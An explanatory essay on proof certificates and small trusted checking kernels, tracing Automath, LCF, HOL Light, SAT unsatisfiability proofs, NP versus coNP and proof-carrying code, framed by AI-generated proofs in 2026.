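# Checkable certificates and small trusted kernels for huge machine-generated proofs

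## Proofs, certificates and the programs that check them

A certificate is a finite piece of data that lets a simple program, called a checker, confirm a claim without repeating the search that established it. The checker reads the claim and the certificate, then accepts or rejects without any searching of its own. Mathematicians and engineers use certificates when a computer produces a proof too long for anyone to read, or when they have reason to distrust the software that produced it. The idea goes back to the late 1960s, and AI has recently increased its use considerably. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that models built by the AI company Anthropic had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*,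 gives the length of the proof as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a machine can check. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take about 200 days.

### Finding and checking

The obvious way to show that 8051 is not prime is to divide it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, goes into 8051 exactly 97 times. Someone given the note "83 × 97" can check the claim with one multiplication (8300 − 249 = 8051). This note is a certificate, and the check works equally well whether the factors came from a careful search, a guess or a faulty program.

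The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. Recovering the two primes from their product by trial division would take longer than the age of the universe. Better methods exist, but no published method makes this practical on an ordinary computer.

A certificate proves only the claim it was made for. The factorization 83 × 97 proves that 8051 is composite, but not that 83 and 97 are prime. A prime has no such factorization, so proving that a number is prime takes a different kind of evidence. Van Doorn and Ashworth (2019) ran into this problem on a forum for Lean users while discussing how to prove that a given number is the next prime after another. A factorization would show that each number in between is composite. For the prime itself, Ashworth proposed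 a special certificate that an outside program could compute.

Many other puzzles are also harder to solve than to check. Solving a Sudoku may take painstaking work, but checking a completed grid takes seconds, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Computer scientists make this comparison exact by counting steps. They call a method fast if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³ (a "polynomial" bound). P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast method can check. The P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are the same. It was publicly unsettled in late November 2026, and Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had each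 just proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, point out that if P = NP, a single algorithm could take any statement of set theory and any number n, and decide within a polynomial number of steps whether the statement has a proof of length n or less. This is because a written proof can be checked quickly, so the question of whether one of that length exists lies in NP. If P = NP, checking a given proof would be just as reliable, but it would save less work compared with searching for one.

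### Formal proofs and what people have to trust

A formal proof is a document with a precise syntax, in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. In *A foundational approach to proof certificates*, Miller defines it as something that machines generate and check, with no assumption that people can read it. In *Communicating and trusting proofs*, Miller argues that proofs have always served two purposes, explaining why a theorem holds and certifying that it does. A good textbook proof, which is an argument addressed to a colleague, does both, but a proof of 17.4 million lines mainly certifies the theorem, at least until someone extracts the ideas from it.

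People write formal proofs with a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. Most of the software in a proof assistant helps people find proofs by suggesting steps, filling in routine arguments and looking up known results. Only one part, the kernel, decides whether a step is valid. Davenport (2024), in *Towards Verified Polynomial Factorisation*, explains that nobody has to trust the rest because an error there yields a "proof" that the kernel rejects. Such an error only wastes time. Harrison (2023), in *HOL Light from the foundations*, says that a prover becomes dramatically more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of its code.

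A checker should be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A soundness bug is an error that makes it accept such a proof. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything is sound. A useful checker must also accept proofs of a wide range of true statements, and designers introduce bugs as they extend that range or make the program faster.

Trusting a proof takes more than a perfect kernel. The trusted base of a result is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to be worth believing: the logic, the checker, the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, the hardware, and the human reading of the statement. CakeML is a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. In describing it, Yong Kiam Tan lists code in the trusted base that is easy to overlook and usually unverified: the tools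 that export a program from the proof assistant, the routines that parse text and read files, and the compilers and assemblers that process the exported program.

### Formulas that can and cannot be made true

Much of the history of machine-generated proofs concerns a very simple kind of statement. It uses variables that can each be true or false. A clause is a list of variables, some of them negated, joined by "or", and a formula is a set of clauses that must all hold at once. If some choice of values makes every clause true, the formula is satisfiable. If none does, it is unsatisfiable. Pollitt, in *Efficient Certificate Checking*, uses a small example with two variables and four clauses:

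- x or y
- x or not-y
- not-x or y
- not-x or not-y

The formula is satisfiable without its last clause, and the certificate is the assignment "x true, y true". With all four clauses it is unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one clause. A short proof reaches the same conclusion without checking every assignment. If x were false, the first clause would require y to be true and the second would require it to be false, so x must be true. Then the third clause requires y to be true, and the fourth requires it to be false. The proof has three steps, which derive x, then y, then a contradiction.

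A SAT solver is a program that decides whether such a formula is satisfiable. Engineers and mathematicians translate questions into these formulas because SAT solvers are good at deciding them. For example, a formula can combine a description of a circuit with the condition that its output is wrong. A satisfying assignment is then an input that triggers a fault, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuit has no such fault.

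It is much easier to check that a formula is satisfiable than that it is unsatisfiable. For a satisfiable formula with a million variables, the certificate is a million true-or-false values, which a checker can confirm in one pass through the clauses. For an unsatisfiable formula, the solver has to show that every assignment fails. A complete table of assignments for n variables has 2ⁿ rows. With 100 variables that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, and a machine checking a billion rows per second would take about 40 trillion years. Reasoning in steps can shorten the work enormously, as it did in the small example, but the resulting proof can still be very large. One proof from 2016 took up 200 terabytes.

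How much work reasoning saves depends on the rules of the proof system. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes with one pigeon to a hole. As a formula, it has a variable for each pigeon and hole, a clause saying that each pigeon sits somewhere, and a clause forbidding each pair of pigeons to share each hole. Eleven pigeons and ten holes give 110 variables and 561 clauses. Simple counting shows that no arrangement works, but weak proof systems have no good way to express counting, and their shortest proofs grow exponentially, as Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) notes. Cook and Reckhow used the same principle to show that a richer system can avoid that growth by letting a proof introduce abbreviations for formulas, and abbreviations of those abbreviations.

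### Whether short proofs always exist

This raises the possibility that some proof system gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof. Cook and Reckhow restated the question in terms of complexity classes. They defined a proof system as any format in which a fast program can check proofs, every true statement of the relevant kind has a proof, and no false statement does. A system's proofs are "short" if their length stays below some fixed polynomial in the length of the formula. The restatement uses NP and its counterpart coNP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short, quickly checkable certificate. Satisfiability is in NP, and unsatisfiability is in coNP.

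They proved that a proof system with short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas exists exactly when NP = coNP. They stated the result for tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment; a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology. Reckhow (1975) had already given the equivalence in a doctoral thesis. If such a system exists, its short proofs are certificates of unsatisfiability, so unsatisfiability is in NP. Every problem in coNP translates quickly into a question about unsatisfiability, so all of coNP lies in NP, and exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the reverse inclusion. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then unsatisfiability is in NP, so by definition some fast checker accepts a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula, and this checker is the required proof system.

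NP = coNP would mean that some way of writing proofs gives every unsatisfiable formula a short one. If the classes differ, every way of writing proofs will leave some unsatisfiable formulas without a short proof. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system has short proofs for all of them, and Go Check Yourself still listed the links between proof length and NP versus coNP as open in December 2026. The result concerns worst cases, and many unsatisfiable formulas that arise in practice have manageable proofs. It also concerns only whether a short proof exists, and finding one may still be hard.

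The best general upper bound on proof length was exponential in 1979 and remained so until October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding satisfiability takes exponential time even when no clause has more than three literals. The model found an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with clauses of bounded width in less than exponential time. A complete record of a run that ends in a count of zero is a checkable proof of unsatisfiability, so the same bound applies to the length of proofs. The new bound is still far above any polynomial. The algorithm also has no practical effect, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

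### Three questions behind an accepted proof

After a checker accepts a proof, anyone relying on the result still has to ask whether the formal statement is the one they meant, which axioms the proof used, and whether the checker is correct.

No checker can tell whether a formal statement is the one its author intended, because it only checks the proof against the statement. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this danger "specification risk" and cite a theorem from Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, that gives the derivative of xᵖ as p·xᵖ⁻¹ without conditions. The square root (p = ½) has no derivative at zero, where its graph is vertical. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a derivative wherever it does not exist, and the right-hand side also evaluates to 0 at x = 0, so the theorem is valid in Lean but misleading to anyone who reads it as ordinary calculus.

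The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed the same kind of human scrutiny, even though a machine had already checked the derivation. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) compared the manuscript with the Lean version and found that the formal theorem has a slightly weaker running time, with (log log n)² in the exponent where the manuscript has log log n. Either version refutes the hypothesis. Szeider examined the Lean statement separately and judged that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. OpenAI also commissioned an outside group that includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

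The axioms, which are statements a proof may use without justification, are easier to inspect. A proof that adds a false axiom can establish anything. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, and most mathematics in Lean needs at most three. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one lets mathematicians merge objects they regard as equivalent, and one picks an element from any collection that has one. Any other axiom in the list should be explained. The list also shows whether a proof depends on "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts for a missing argument. Freer and Subramanian mention a formal proof about the Noperthedron, a solid that refutes the conjecture that every convex polyhedron can have a hole big enough for a copy of itself to pass through. In March 2026 that proof still contained one "sorry", in place of the check of about 18.7 million regions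 that makes up most of the computation. Authors can also run a large calculation with Lean's compiler, which may be 10,000 times faster than the kernel, but readers must then trust the compiler too, and it appears in the list.

Users can read the checker, test it, replace it or prove it correct. Lean's kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, short enough for a determined expert to study. Independent programmers have written other kernels for Lean, including Nanoda in Rust, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the same form in another. Pollitt ranks the options for SAT solvers by increasing trust: simply running the solver, testing it, having it produce certificates, checking those with a verified checker (one whose correctness has a machine-checked proof), and verifying the solver itself. Most of the practical effort has gone into certificates and verified checkers, because solvers are large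 and their developers keep changing them.

Freer and Subramanian conclude that people can have high confidence in whatever the kernel accepts, however complex and unreliable the AI system that searches for the proof, because the checker is small and independent of the search. So far this holds for mathematics and for some software. People who assess AI systems for danger would like something similar, and a few of the claims they care about come with natural certificates. For example, a system that can factor a large number can prove it by printing the factors. A claim that a system cannot or will not do something harmful looks more like a claim of unsatisfiability, and it is far from obvious how to write it as a formula. Can assessors make an AI system that knows more than they do hand over evidence that they can check mechanically?

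## 1967 to the 1990s: Automath, LCF and the small trusted checker

Around 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began designing Automath, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn’s early proof checker Automath*, describe it as the first working theorem prover. De Bruijn imagined every mathematician having a machine on the desk to verify their work, and in 1968 he expected such machines within five years. *Proofs, proofs, proofs, and proofs* (2010) quotes him conceding, 23 years later, that the field had not got that far.

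Automath checked proofs but did not look for them. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topic, and a program that checks them to a student, who has to digest whatever arrives. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Robin Milner built another checker, called LCF. Automath keeps the whole proof so that anyone can check it again, while LCF keeps only the theorem and relies on protected code to have built it correctly. Most of today's proof assistants use one of these designs or a mix of both.

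### A proof as an object with a type

Programming languages attach a type, such as "whole number" or "text", to each expression and reject a program that multiplies a number by text. De Bruijn wrote types with a colon, read as "is a". In "3 : natural number", the object is 3 and the type is "natural number". Automath extends this to proofs. If p proves the statement X, then p is an object and its type is "proof of X".

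De Bruijn explained the idea with a theorem about two functions p and q: if x is a real number and p(x) > 3, then q(x) < 5. To apply it to a + b, an author must give the machine an object of type "real number", which is a + b, and an object of type "proof of p(a + b) > 3", which the author supplies by pointing to an earlier line. The machine checks both in the same way, without having to distinguish numbers from proofs. The theorem works like a function that takes these two inputs and returns a proof that q(a + b) < 5.

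A proof of "X implies Y" is therefore a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y, and its type is written X → Y. A proof of "X and Y" is a pair containing a proof of each. Three basic operations are enough to handle "and":

- pair takes a proof of X and a proof of Y, and returns a proof of "X and Y"
- left takes a proof of "X and Y", and returns a proof of X
- right takes a proof of "X and Y", and returns a proof of Y

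Suppose the theorem to prove is that "A and B" implies "B and A". The proof is a function that takes the pair apart and puts it back together in the opposite order:

λh : (A and B). pair(right(h), left(h))

The Greek letter λ introduces a function, and h is the name of its input. The checker computes a type for each part of the expression, starting with the smallest parts and working outward.

| Part of the term | What the checker does | Type |
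|---|---|---|
| h | Confirms that "A and B" is a well-formed statement and records h as a proof of it | A and B |
| right(h) | Looks up "right", which needs a proof of an "and" statement, and confirms that h is one | B |
| left(h) | Makes the same check for "left" | A |
| pair(right(h), left(h)) | Combines the two types in the order given | B and A |
| The whole function | Puts the type of the input before the type of the output | (A and B) → (B and A) |

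Finally, the checker compares the computed type with the theorem the author stated, and accepts the proof because they match. If the author had written pair(left(h), right(h)) by mistake, the term would still be well formed, but its type would be (A and B) → (A and B), which is a different theorem, so the checker would reject the proof. Checking the proof is type checking, and the term is a certificate for the theorem.

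An Automath text, which de Bruijn called a book, is a sequence of lines. Each line makes an assumption, defines a name or postulates something. Geuvers and Nederpelt show how this works for the lemma that if a set A is contained in B and B in C, then A is contained in C. The assumptions include a proof u that A is contained in B, a proof v that B is contained in C, an element x, and a proof z that x is in A. Applying u to x and z gives a proof, named d1, that x is in B. Applying v to x and d1 gives a proof that x is in C. Two more lines turn the assumptions about x into the inputs of a function, which completes the proof.

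To check the line that introduces d1, the checker has to apply u as a function. The type of u is "A is contained in B", which does not look like a function type, so the checker must first replace it with its definition, "for every x, if x is in A then x is in B". Even a very simple checker therefore has to do some computing to see that two types are the same, and this step accounts for much of the complexity of later kernels.

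In the 1970s L.S. van Benthem Jutting tested Automath by translating all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which builds up the number systems from basic axioms. De Bruijn reported that the translation followed Landau in every detail and that speed was never a problem, although memory was. Geuvers and Nederpelt count only 26 lines, out of more than a thousand, that postulate something, so a sceptical reader can find all of the book's assumptions there. De Bruijn also taught a course on Automath almost every year between 1971 and 1984, and most of the students, who had no training in logic, produced a complete machine-checked proof in about 100 hours.

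### The de Bruijn criterion

A checker for such a language can be short even when the proofs are enormous, because it only has to apply a few rules correctly. Barendregt and Wiedijk wrote in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that a proof may take up several megabytes, but a mathematician or logician can read the program that verifies it, and anyone who still doubts the result can check the proof with a program they trust. They made this a general standard, the de Bruijn criterion, which a system meets if it is a "Mathematical Assistant satisfying the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The name probably comes from Barendregt, who was using it in lectures by 2003.

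Writers have used the term "de Bruijn criterion" for two slightly different requirements. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, credits de Bruijn with the demand that the checking program be small enough for a person to verify by hand. The earlier definition also requires a proof that somebody else can check. A system that has a tiny kernel but discards its proofs therefore meets only the 2007 version. This explains why some writers say LCF-style systems satisfy the criterion and others present LCF as the alternative to it.

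De Bruijn did not think that a small checker made mathematics certain, because the rest of the trusted base could still fail. He saw no way to reach an absolute guarantee, though he considered computers better than people at mechanical checking in every respect. He also saw little value in using a system to establish its own reliability, just as a listener should ask someone else when a storyteller insists that a story is true. This need for an independent check is the best argument for keeping proofs in a form that a program written by someone else can read.

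### Milner's alternative

Milner ran into the memory problem at Stanford University while building a proof checker for the Logic for Computable Functions (LCF). Paulson (2018) writes in *Computational Logic* that users of this first version had to write out long sequences of obvious steps, and that the stored proofs took up too much memory. The laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared, according to Paulson (2022) in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.

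After moving to Edinburgh, Milner designed a new system that carried out the steps of a proof without recording them, keeping only the resulting theorem. Michael Gordon, who worked on it, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who wipes off earlier steps to make room for later ones. The difficulty was ensuring that only proof steps could produce a theorem. Otherwise, a user could type in a false statement and label it a theorem.

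Milner's solution was to make theorems an abstract type, which hides how its values are made so that only a fixed list of functions can create them. Edinburgh LCF called this type thm. Its predefined values were the axioms, and its functions were the rules of inference. For example, the rule for "and" is a function called CONJ, which takes theorems φ and ψ and returns the theorem "φ and ψ". If φ and ψ depend on temporary assumptions, the new theorem depends on all of them. If a program tries to create a theorem any other way, the programming language's type checker rejects it before it runs.

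The earlier example takes five calls in this style:

1. Assume "A and B". The result is the theorem "A and B", with itself as an assumption.
2. Apply the rule that extracts the right half. The result is B, under the same assumption.
3. Apply the rule that extracts the left half to the theorem from step 1. The result is A, under the same assumption.
4. Apply CONJ to the theorems from steps 2 and 3, in that order. The result is "B and A", under the same assumption.
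5. Turn the assumption into a condition. The result is "A and B implies B and A", with no assumptions left.

The steps correspond closely to the rows of the Automath table, but after the last call the computer can erase everything except the final theorem. Anyone who trusts the rules can also trust that theorem, because it came from a rule applied to earlier theorems, each of which was an axiom or also came from a rule.

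This protection let users write their own shortcuts, called tactics, in ML, the programming language that came with Edinburgh LCF. A tactic works backward from a goal. For example, one tactic splits the goal "φ and ψ" into the goals φ and ψ, and once both are proved, it calls CONJ to combine them. A faulty tactic can keep users from proving the theorem they wanted, Paulson notes, but an error in the code for a rule could produce a false theorem.

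### HOL Light's ten rules

HOL Light, a descendant of Edinburgh LCF written by John Harrison, takes this approach to an extreme. Its kernel has 430 lines of code by Harrison's count. They contain ten rules of inference, two ways of introducing definitions and three axioms. The axioms say that an infinite collection exists, that functions with the same values are equal, and that one can choose an element from any collection that has one. The ten rules are:

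- Any term equals itself.
- If s = t and t = u, then s = u.
- If two functions are equal and two inputs are equal, the results of applying them are equal.
- If two expressions are equal, the functions that they define are equal.
- Applying the function "x goes to t" to x gives t.
- Any statement follows from itself.
- If p = q and p holds, then q holds.
- If p follows from q and q follows from p, then p = q.
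- A theorem stays true when terms replace its variables.
- A theorem stays true when types replace its type variables.

Even the fact that s = t implies t = s is missing from this list, and HOL Light derives it in five kernel calls. The equality sign counts as a function here, and applying it to s gives the function "s = …", which still needs a right-hand side. The first call shows that the equality sign equals itself, as any term does. The second combines this with s = t to show that the functions "s = …" and "t = …" are equal. The third gives s = s. The fourth applies the two equal functions to s, which shows that the statement "s = s" equals the statement "t = s". The fifth uses the rule that if p = q and p holds, then q holds, to derive t = s from s = s.

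A user calls the derived rule by name and never sees these steps. Most of HOL Light consists of layers of such programs, including those for "and", "implies" and ordinary arithmetic, and all of them end in calls to the same ten functions. The Flyspeck project used HOL Light for most of a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, counts about 1.3 billion primitive steps in the main part of that proof. The scripts that produced them have about 450,000 lines, with an average of roughly 2,500 steps per line, excluding those from the standard libraries.

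This protection depends on the programming language. HOL Light uses OCaml, a dialect of ML, and OCaml at that time let programs alter text in place. Adams printed a five-line program that uses this to temporarily rename the constant "true" so that the kernel treats it as "false". The program obtains "false" as a theorem and then restores the name, leaving no trace. OCaml also has an undocumented function that can give a value any type, including the type of theorems. Earlier in the same article, Adams altered a sample of Flyspeck code so that HOL Light would accept a false theorem, and told readers only several pages later, to show how hard such tricks are to spot.

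### Keeping the proof or throwing it away

Barendregt and Wiedijk call stored proofs "petrified" and discarded ones "ephemeral". People who distrust both the author and the author's software can check a stored proof with a program of their own. An LCF-style system discards its proofs, so they can only rerun the original script in the same system, with the same kernel.

Paulson, who built the LCF-style proof assistant Isabelle, accepts that a sceptic has to trust the kernel and that an LCF system delivers no certificate. But he does not think storing every step is worthwhile, because proofs have grown as fast as computers and it is still easy to run out of memory. He also complains that advocates of stored proofs treat the alternative as a moral failing while using many tricks to keep their own proof objects small. He would rather have proof scripts that people can read. A mathematician who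 distrusts computers will not be reassured by a kernel or by an independent checker, which is still a lot of code. A readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, because the argument will not go the way the reader expects.

De Bruijn objected to programs that fill a gap in a proof and report only that they have succeeded. He called these "black box systems" and considered them slightly against the ethical principles of the field, even if they were fast. He wanted the program to return the missing argument in the user's own language. People can then inspect any part of a machine-made proof, even if nobody ever reads it in full.

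The two sides disagree more about computing resources than about logic, and exporting a proof now takes far fewer resources than it once did. An LCF-style system can write each step to a file as it performs it. According to Adams, an early exporter for two of HOL Light's predecessors could handle only several thousand steps. Adams later exported the 1.3 billion steps of the main part of Flyspeck as 159 megabytes of compressed files. That is about one bit per step, because the format groups some primitive steps together and proofs are very repetitive. Exporting the proof increased its running time from 3.5 hours to 7. HOL Zero, a separate system that Adams built mainly to be trustworthy, then rechecked the files in about 6 hours, and a modified HOL Light did so in just over 30 minutes. The recheck left out Flyspeck's largest computations, which take about 5,000 hours. Still, it makes Paulson's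 point about memory much weaker, because an LCF system can discard the proof from its working memory and still leave a copy for others.

Rocq and Lean combine the two designs. Both build a proof term for every theorem, and in both only the kernel can admit a theorem. *What is the kernel?*, by the programmer ammkrn, explains that Lean can export these terms to a file for an outside checker. Readers do not have to trust the export program, because the outside checker can display the theorem it has checked and they can compare it with the one they wanted. However, the version of Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, that Adams examined printed the names of the theorems it had checked but not their statements.

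### Why kernels grow

Small kernels are valuable, but not every proof assistant has one of only a few hundred lines. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, and Adams both counted the lines of code in kernels and found a wide range of sizes. Their counts differ because they drew the boundary of the kernel in different places. Adams, for instance, included supporting library code.

| System | Wiedijk's count | Adams's count |
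|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 700 | 900 |
| HOL Zero | – | 1,250 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 18,000 (includes code outside the kernel) |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | – |
| ProofPower | 7,000 | – |
| Coq, now Rocq | 14,000 | 13,100 |

Lean's 8,000-line kernel is between HOL Light's and Rocq's in size. Metamath Zero, a more recent system by Mario Carneiro, is designed to have a checker at the simple end of this range. Its proof files spell out every substitution and every use of a definition, so the checker has to infer almost nothing.

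Rocq and Lean have larger kernels partly because they support inductive types, which let users define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The kernels of Rocq and Lean derive the principle of mathematical induction from this definition, while HOL Light's users have to prove it. But some inductive definitions are contradictory. Suppose a type called Bad has one constructor, which turns any proof that Bad is empty into a member of Bad. Any member of Bad must then contain a proof that Bad has no members, which is a contradiction, so Bad is empty. But the constructor turns this proof into a member of Bad. The kernel has to recognize and reject every such definition, including those where the contradiction arises indirectly through several other types.

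Supporting computation adds code to the kernel. De Bruijn gave the example of 239 × 4649 = 1,111,111, which no mathematician would prove from axioms. If a kernel writes numbers as successors of 0, the right-hand side alone has 1,111,111 successor symbols. Many systems instead adopt what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the Poincaré Principle, under which certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can confirm them. A proof of the four colour theorem, which requires checks on 633 map configurations and millions of cases, can then consist largely of the instruction to run a program. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that this makes the de Bruijn criterion somewhat harder to meet, because the checker must be able to run programs, but argue that the basic steps of a computation are simple. HOL Light has no such principle, so it turned each of Flyspeck's roughly 23,000 non-linear inequalities into kernel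 steps, and these account for nearly all of the 5,000 hours.

Much of the remaining code exists to save time. In the late 1990s Bruno Barras formalized the theory behind Coq and extracted a working checker from it, a few hundred lines long and proved correct. Wiedijk notes that nobody uses it, and that the real kernel has more than ten thousand lines. Faster kernels use special representations for common data. Lean's kernel, for example, has built-in support for whole numbers and text. According to ammkrn, anyone who writes an outside checker with the same feature is probably also trusting a library for arithmetic on large numbers.

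A small kernel can be fast. In *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, Färber (2021) rewrote the core of Dedukti, which checks proofs from many proof assistants, in files that can run to gigabytes. The new version is small, can check several proofs at once, and was faster than Dedukti on all five collections of proofs in the comparison.

The size of a checker matters because errors have turned up in the complicated parts. Adams lists several that let users of Coq 8.4 derive a contradiction, including one in the treatment of types with more than 255 constructors and one in the test that a recursive function eventually stops. The developers usually fixed such errors within weeks, but Adams found their frequency unnerving in such a mature system. In 2026, AI systems found more errors in the checkers.

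### The de Bruijn factor

A small kernel requires whoever writes the proof to supply more detail. De Bruijn estimated that a careful mathematical text becomes perhaps 10 or 20 times longer in Automath, but stressed that this ratio stays the same as the book goes on. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk named the ratio after de Bruijn and measured it by dividing the size of the formal file by the size of the ordinary text, after compressing both so that long variable names and blank space would not distort the result.

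| Text | Language | Ratio | Ratio after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's textbook | Automath | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Part of a paper on finite topology | Mizar | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 6.7 | 4.1 |

Mizar, a proof checker from Poland, fills in more steps by itself than Automath does. Wiedijk suggests that the topology paper left out more detail than Landau's book, which offset the savings in text. Paulson (2021), in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, regrets that little mathematics is written as carefully as Landau's.

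The ratio stays constant only if the formal language lets authors define abbreviations and reuse theorems, as Automath's named lines do. Without these, texts can grow exponentially. Paulson cites a calculation by the logician Adrian Mathias that the number 1, as defined in the French group Bourbaki's foundations of mathematics, takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols to write out in full.

Formalizing mathematics increases the work by more than the factor of four in length. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person about a week, ten times as long as writing a good informal version. At that rate, a 300-page book would take about six years. Wiedijk proposed a "de Bruijn threshold", a value of the length factor below which mathematicians would start to use proof checkers for serious work. Barendregt and Wiedijk knew of no mathematician at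 the time of their writing who used one to check or develop new results.

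## 1996 to 2011: programs that must supply a proof with their output

A single bad instruction in a stranger's program can corrupt the whole system that runs it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the stranger send a proof of safety along with the program, which they called proof-carrying code. The "kernel" in their title is the core of an operating system, not the kernel of a proof assistant.

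Their test case was the packet filter, a small program that examines each packet arriving from a network and decides whether to pass it to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system's memory, where a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything. The usual protection was to check every memory access while the filter ran, which slowed it down. A digital signature avoided the slowdown, but it only identified the code's supplier.

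### The host sets the policy

The receiving system, or host, first publishes a safety policy. This has three parts: a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it starts the program; a set of proof rules; and a procedure that turns any program into a formula called its verification condition. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy. The exchange then goes as follows:

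1. The supplier writes the program, computes its verification condition and proves it.
2. The supplier sends the machine code together with the proof.
3. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received.
4. The host checks that the proof establishes this formula.
5. If it does, the host runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

The third step prevents the supplier from attaching a valid proof of some other, harmless statement. In Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, both sides compute the formula this way, and the host has to trust only its own policy and a simple proof checker.

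Necula and Lee illustrated the procedure with a table in which the host keeps a tag and a data word for each user, with the data word stored 8 bytes after the tag. The user's program may read both words, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the program starts, register r0 holds the address of the tag. Their example program adds one to the data word if the policy allows it. The procedure works backward from the last instruction, computing at each step what must be true for the rest of the program to be safe.

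| Instruction, from last to first | What must hold before it runs |
|---|---|
| Return | Nothing |
| Store the new value at address r1 | r1 is writable |
| Skip the store if r2, the tag, is zero | If r2 is not zero, r1 is writable |
| Add one to the data in r0 | The same |
| Load the tag from r1 − 8 into r2 | r1 − 8 is readable; if the word there is not zero, r1 is writable |
| Load the data from r0 + 8 into r0 | The same, and r0 + 8 is readable |
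| Set r1 to r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable; if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not zero, r0 + 8 is writable |

The supplier has to derive the last row from the precondition that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and that r0 + 8 is writable if the word at r0 is not zero. The two match once the supplier shows that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. This step needs a rule because a 64-bit register wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. The rule applies only if r0 is a valid register value, which the precondition also guarantees. The code and proof together took up 340 bytes, and the host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

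If an attacker deletes the instruction that skips the store, the verification condition requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't prove this new condition, so the host rejects the program. If the enclosed proof also proves the verification condition for the changed code, the host accepts the altered program, which is still safe.

### The packet-filter experiment

The policy for packet filters allowed a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but to write only to the scratch area. The filter could not touch certain reserved registers, and it could only jump forward, which guaranteed that it would finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175-megahertz DEC Alpha computer.

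| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Producing one took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and the theorem prover sometimes couldn't continue until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. The checker was about five pages of C. It used the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small language in which checking a proof means checking its type, as in Automath.

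The filters ran about ten times faster than those of the BSD Packet Filter, which interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran, and about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into the machine code. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 when compared with the filter with inserted checks. At the roughly 1,000 packets per second that Necula and Lee measured on their network, this took about 1 second and 28 seconds, respectively.

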